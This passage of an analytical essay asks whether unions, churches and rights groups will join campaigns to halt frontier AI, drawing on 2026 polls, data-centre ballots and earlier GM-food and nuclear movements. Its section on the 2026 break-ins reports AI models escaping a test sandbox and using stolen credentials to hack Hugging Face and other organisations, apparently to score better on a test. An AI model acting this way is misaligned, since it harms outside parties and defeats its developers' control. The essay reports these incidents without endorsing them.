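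Frontier AI has roughly followed the earlier pattern. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies signed one statement, whereas the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had to bring religious and community leaders together in New Orleans before it could get a joint text from them. The meeting shows that an organiser with money can create ties between leaders fairly quickly, although people who have met once may not stay in touch.

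### The break-ins of 2026

Chernobyl increased protest where an anti-nuclear movement was already active and had little effect elsewhere. If AI follows that pattern, an alarming AI incident should help existing campaigners first and reach other organisations only through them.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment. The models found an unknown flaw that gave them internet access, then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, apparently to do better on the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic and Meta have also revealed that their models hacked outside organisations during tests.

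These incidents were much more closely connected to the feared danger than Dolly the sheep was to GM soya, because they were small examples of AI systems acting outside their makers' control. But they had no victim most people would recognise. Few churchgoers had heard of Hugging Face, and none had become ill or lost money as a result, so the incidents were further from ordinary life than BSE.

The companies' own staff were among the first to respond, publishing their statement on 28 July. Activity increased again in September. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and four days later Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. Arab News described the UN human rights chief's letter of 14 September as part of the same outcry. The 22 leaders mentioned both the break-ins and the warnings, so it is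 hard to tell which moved them, but the gap of several weeks suggests the warnings mattered a good deal.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration, the Pope's encyclical and the World Council of Churches' statement on military AI all came before the break-ins, so the break-ins cannot have prompted them.

The break-ins may still bring in large membership organisations, which take longer to decide. The Women's Institutes, for example, could not vote before June 2027 on a resolution prompted by the break-ins if they followed their ordinary process. That few more unions and churches had joined the campaign by December 2026 is therefore weak evidence that they were indifferent to the break-ins.

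### A worried public with other priorities

In a survey of 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

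In June, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase came in the first two years, long before the break-ins. The June survey also predates them, and the September survey asked different questions, so comparing the two cannot show whether the break-ins changed anyone's mind.

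In an April survey, 51.9 per cent of Americans were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics, making this their third most common fear, after corrupt officials and a world war. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the survey, says AI entered the top ten for the first time. But the researchers had never asked specifically about AI before, so it could not have appeared earlier, however frightened people were.

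Support for restraining AI could easily prove wide but shallow, as support for the nuclear freeze did. Before the 2026 election, voters gave priority to the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Afterwards, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

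However, in an NBC News exit poll cited in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. The two polls need not contradict each other. When people have to choose what mattered most, nearly all of them can choose something other than AI, even if most would call AI important when asked about it separately. Data centres are also only one part of AI as an issue, and a voter may care about the noise and the electricity bill without thinking much about the technology.

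Harrison had anticipated the argument that such low rankings show people do not care. In an earlier survey, fewer than 0.5 per cent of Americans named AI as the most important issue, but just as few named Medicare or Social Security, which are politically risky to cut. This is a good reason not to rely on one question. But powerful organisations already defend pensioners' benefits, while a campaign over AI still has to recruit groups to support it.

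These polls suggest that few union or church members would object if their leaders took a cautious position on AI. They are much weaker evidence that members would want to pay for a campaign.

### Jobs, rights and the data centre next door

A data centre, like a waste dump beside a village, concentrates its harm on the people who live nearby. Olson's theory therefore predicts that people will organise against data centres much more readily than against loss of control, and in 2026 they did. That November, opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have supported them.

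Campaigners for restraint would like to count these votes as votes against unsafe AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the four organisations suing the developers, said that data centres represent people's fear of losing their jobs to AI. A survey of 1,000 adults in August gives his view limited support. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports the survey's finding that 65 per cent opposed a data centre in their own community. When respondents explained their views in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of power and water. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

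General attitudes to AI have some influence on opposition to data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters expected AI to do more harm than good, and that those voters opposed having a data centre nearby. But a residents' association that defeats a data centre may take no further interest in AI.

Jobs connect AI to unions more directly. In Pew's survey, 71 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who feared that technology would make their own job obsolete rose seven percentage points in a year, to 27 per cent. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic candidates, met young union members in Michigan who were afraid of spending years and borrowing money to learn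 a trade that AI would then take over.

When an interviewer asked Mamo what politicians could do for these workers, he suggested training and perhaps rules on layoffs, and admitted that nobody had a full answer. Unions know how to bargain over both. A halt to frontier AI would protect some jobs, but a union can get training or notice of layoffs from one employer without waiting for an international agreement. Frame bridging should therefore lead unions to focus mostly on AI at work and perhaps also sign a call for restraint. The Trades Union Congress's extensive work on AI in the workplace fits this prediction.

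Rights groups have less trouble connecting catastrophic risk with their usual work, because they can object to the power of the companies as well as the danger of their products. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, complained in his September letter that people were "almost entirely reliant on a small number of powerful companies" to make the right choices. A rights group can agree with that without estimating the probability of extinction.

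Harrison recommended much the same change to protesters, who were using slogans such as "10% chance of extinction is too high". They tended to blame an arms race or "Moloch", their name for competition that leads everyone to a bad result. Harrison thought they should blame the companies instead, because people rarely march against an abstraction. Mamo's voters had no clear culprit either. He said they felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any one thing.

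### Pressure without supermarkets

British campaigners could put pressure on the seed industry through supermarkets, without waiting for a law. Campaigners against AI have no equivalent, because AI companies sell directly to users or supply other firms' software, and give much of their product away free. Harrison pointed out that AI has too many uses for a boycott to be practical, and that OpenAI, which had lost $540 million in 2022, was not building its models for quick profit.

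The argument about profit is becoming outdated. Nolan describes an industry under enormous commercial pressure by 2026, and a company that needs revenue has more reason to listen to large customers. Staff unions in schools and hospitals could ask their employers not to buy certain models, much as councils kept GM ingredients out of school meals. But while a council could remove the ingredients completely from its own kitchens, a hospital that refuses a chatbot cannot stop the developer from training a more dangerous one.

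*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), a companion to the GM study, describes a much easier target. Harvard scientists planned to test equipment in northern Sweden for an experiment in cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The first flight would not have released any particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, demanded that Harvard cancel the project, and about a month later its advisory committee put the flight on hold. Universities care about such objections, and Harvard had invested little in the experiment. Harrison thought large companies would be less responsive, so the best time to press AI researchers may have been the 2010s, when many more of them worked in universities.

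Permits for data centres are now among the few decisions that local organisations can influence. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas announced that the state would stop issuing new permits. When Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, the state shut down its automatic system. Here an established consumer organisation put staff time into something it could change. The effect of such work on frontier AI is harder to judge, because a company refused in one county can apply in the next, and nobody knows how many refusals it would take to slow the training of new models.

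### Developers who warn about their own product

Some AI developers warn about their own product, which removes one of the biggest obstacles that campaigners over GM food and nanotechnology faced. A church council that cannot assess the science does not have to choose between an activist and a manufacturer if both describe the danger as serious. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, the council can say it believed the people who built the technology. The organisations behind the September 2026 call for a moratorium used this argument when they cited developers' acceptance of the need to slow down.

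But developers who share campaigners' concern about the danger may not support their remedy. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the AI employees he knew who had signed the July statement did not want a pause. So when an organisation quotes the signatories in support of an immediate halt, most of those employees may oppose what it is asking for.

Some campaigners also distrust the companies' motives. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, expects AI companies to ask for regulation in public while working to keep it weak. Even if the companies are sincere, a union executive who hears that they are arranging their own slowdown may decide to leave the issue to them, much as nuclear freeze volunteers may have left the arms race to Congress.

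### A product that people already use

Harrison noted in 2023 that more than a quarter of the public used AI every day, so a halt might seem a much greater loss than the removal of GM soya from British shops. Organisations would also have to consider members who rely on AI at work.

People who use AI are not necessarily enthusiastic about it, though. In the April fear survey, 46 per cent of those who used AI at least weekly were afraid it would harm politics, compared with 55 per cent of those who never used it. Harrison cited an earlier poll in which frequent users were more worried. Neither result shows that using AI changes people's views, since those who already distrust it may avoid it.

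Harrison also made the stronger point that stopping future models would not take existing ones away. Buchanan heard something similar when he told focus groups that data centres support services such as satellite navigation and Netflix. People answered that those services already seemed to work fine and asked why anyone needed more. Precautionary arguments work best when people already have an adequate substitute, as many users do with current AI models. A membership organisation should therefore find it easier to accept a freeze on new models, as in the November lawsuit, than the September demand to stop selling frontier AI.

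Patients waiting for a new treatment are less likely to be satisfied with current models. A medical charity that believes better AI will speed up research has the same reason to hesitate as a development charity considering Golden Rice.

### Rivalry with China

When Britain kept GM crops out of its fields, British wildlife got the benefit whatever American farmers planted. A country that stops developing frontier AI remains exposed to systems built elsewhere. Suppose American and Chinese developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe:

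risk if both continue = 1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 9.75 per cent

If only the Americans stop, the risk falls to 5 per cent, and they give up all the benefits of new models to remove about half the danger. If Chinese developers respond by taking more chances and the risk they create rises to 10 per cent, the halt leaves everyone slightly worse off. If the Chinese were hurrying only to keep up with the Americans, that risk may fall. The case for a halt by one country therefore depends heavily on how its rival would react, which few churches or consumer bodies can judge.

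The public seems less concerned about the rivalry than the president is. In the September poll, slightly fewer than half of Americans thought competing with China should be a high priority for AI policy, while eight in ten said the same of human control. Republicans gave competition more weight than Democrats did, so an organisation with members in both parties might find the issue divisive.

Harrison argued that such rivalry need not be decisive, because protesters had influenced policy even on nuclear weapons. Harrison based this on estimates that protest raised the chance of President Reagan's change of direction on nuclear weapons by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the chance of the treaties that followed by 5 to 15. The estimate for Europe's halt to GM approvals was 30 to 50 points. These are personal judgements, and all but the GM estimate followed only two to four hours of research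 each.

Harrison's other nuclear cases are less like the American position on AI. Neither Kazakhstan nor Sweden was ahead in a race it expected to win when it stopped. Protesters in Kazakhstan forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989, and the country later gave up the weapons it had inherited. The United States paid for much of the dismantling, but nobody is offering to compensate the United States for abandoning its lead in AI. Sweden dropped its nuclear weapons programme partly because a small arsenal would have done little to protect it.

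The nuclear freeze remains the best precedent. Nolan reports that some experts propose an agreement on AI with similar mutual limits and verification. An organisation can support such an agreement without believing that its own country should stop alone, though it can press only its own government.

### Two objections to talking about catastrophe

Some critics object that AI safety campaigns put people who might die in the future ahead of people AI already harms. Silva and Oduro argue that researchers' priorities follow from the field's origins. They draw on work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace some of the field's ideas to the eugenics movement. They also quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, who said in 2023 that after extinction all other issues would "cease to even matter".

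To test their argument, they analysed the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total and overtook ethics papers. Eleven per cent of safety papers mentioned harms that directly affect society, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

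The classification explains part of this result. The researchers had a language model put each paper into a single category. They defined ethics research to include discrimination, and safety research to centre on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, so a paper mainly about racial bias would usually count as ethics. Still, a paper about the misuse of AI could easily mention who would suffer most, and hardly any did. The study covers conference papers rather than campaigns, but a racial justice organisation that looks at this research to see whether campaigners understand its members will find little evidence that they do.

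Others answer that one demand can serve both groups, since the same few companies build the systems that worry each group. Harrison accepted this in theory but doubted it in practice. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discrimination by AI, had dismissed concern about extinction as "corporate-funded junk science". Harrison also noted that stopping frontier AI would not stop police forces from using facial recognition, which does not need the most advanced models.

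By 2026 that pessimism looked somewhat overdone, since racial justice and labour rights organisations had signed the September call for a moratorium. Whether a demand serves both concerns depends on what it would stop. The September demand would take existing frontier models off the market and make companies liable for harm, while a prohibition on superintelligence would not affect any of the biased systems now in use. FLI combined its prohibition with protections for children and workers, but an organisation that cares only about those protections has reason to ask which of the demands campaigners would give up first in a negotiation.

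Supporters of regulation disagree about this too. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks existing liability law can deal with some specific harms but not with an existential risk. Penniman would rather have comprehensive federal oversight than start with children and address the rest later, because he fears there will not be enough time.

The other objection comes from people who want AI to develop faster, who accuse FLI of "doomerism", or exaggerating the danger. The most obvious reply is that people at AI companies say similar things. An Anthropic employee who had not resigned put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. That makes it difficult to dismiss the fear as ignorance of the technology, but the figure is one person's judgement, and people who already feared AI may have been more likely to take jobs in AI safety.

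A mainstream organisation can avoid defending that figure by arguing that companies should not release systems they cannot control, a view close to that of eight in ten Americans. The accusation is harder to escape if the organisation has signed a demand to prohibit superintelligence, because it must then explain why the danger justifies giving up the benefits.

Silva and Oduro argue that fear of an AI apocalypse has encouraged some believers to try to build superintelligence before anyone else does. They and the critics of doomerism would reject most of each other's politics, but both criticisms give unions a reason to talk about wages and discrimination rather than extinction.

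### Telling recruitment from a list of names

The following observations would help to distinguish a serious commitment from a bare signature.

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Union delegates debate and pass a motion naming a halt to frontier AI | Recruitment, because the members could have refused |
| A union signs a declaration in which a halt is one of 33 principles | A name, because it may have signed for the other 32 |
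| A church pays for a staff post on the subject from its own budget | Recruitment, because the money could have gone elsewhere |
| An AI group pays for a church's event or report | A name, unless the work continues after the grant ends |
| A consumer body asks its members to write to legislators about a halt, and many do | Recruitment at the deepest level |
| A list passes 500 organisations, mostly digital campaign groups or branches of the same network | Names, because concern has not spread far |
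| A union still supports a halt after some of its members say they would lose by it | Recruitment, because support has survived a real cost |

A researcher could collect much of this evidence by writing to the 42 organisations whose logos appear on the Pro-Human AI Declaration. She could ask each one who approved signing it, how many days staff had worked on the subject since, how much of its own money it had spent, and whether it had asked its members to do anything. She should also ask whether it would have signed the prohibition on superintelligence as a separate text. Those that replied would probably be the more active ones, so she would have to report how many did not reply.

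The dates when organisations join would also be useful evidence. If large organisations are waiting for one another, as in the threshold model, several should join soon after a respected one does, rather than after an alarming incident, and its decision to join should come up in the minutes of their meetings.

Union conferences and churches' governing assemblies in 2027 will be a better test than anything in 2026, because their members will have had time to submit motions about the break-ins and the developers' warnings. If hardly any of these bodies debate a halt, it will more likely be because members see a halt as somebody else's business, or don't know whom to press for one, than because the issue lacked publicity or public concern.
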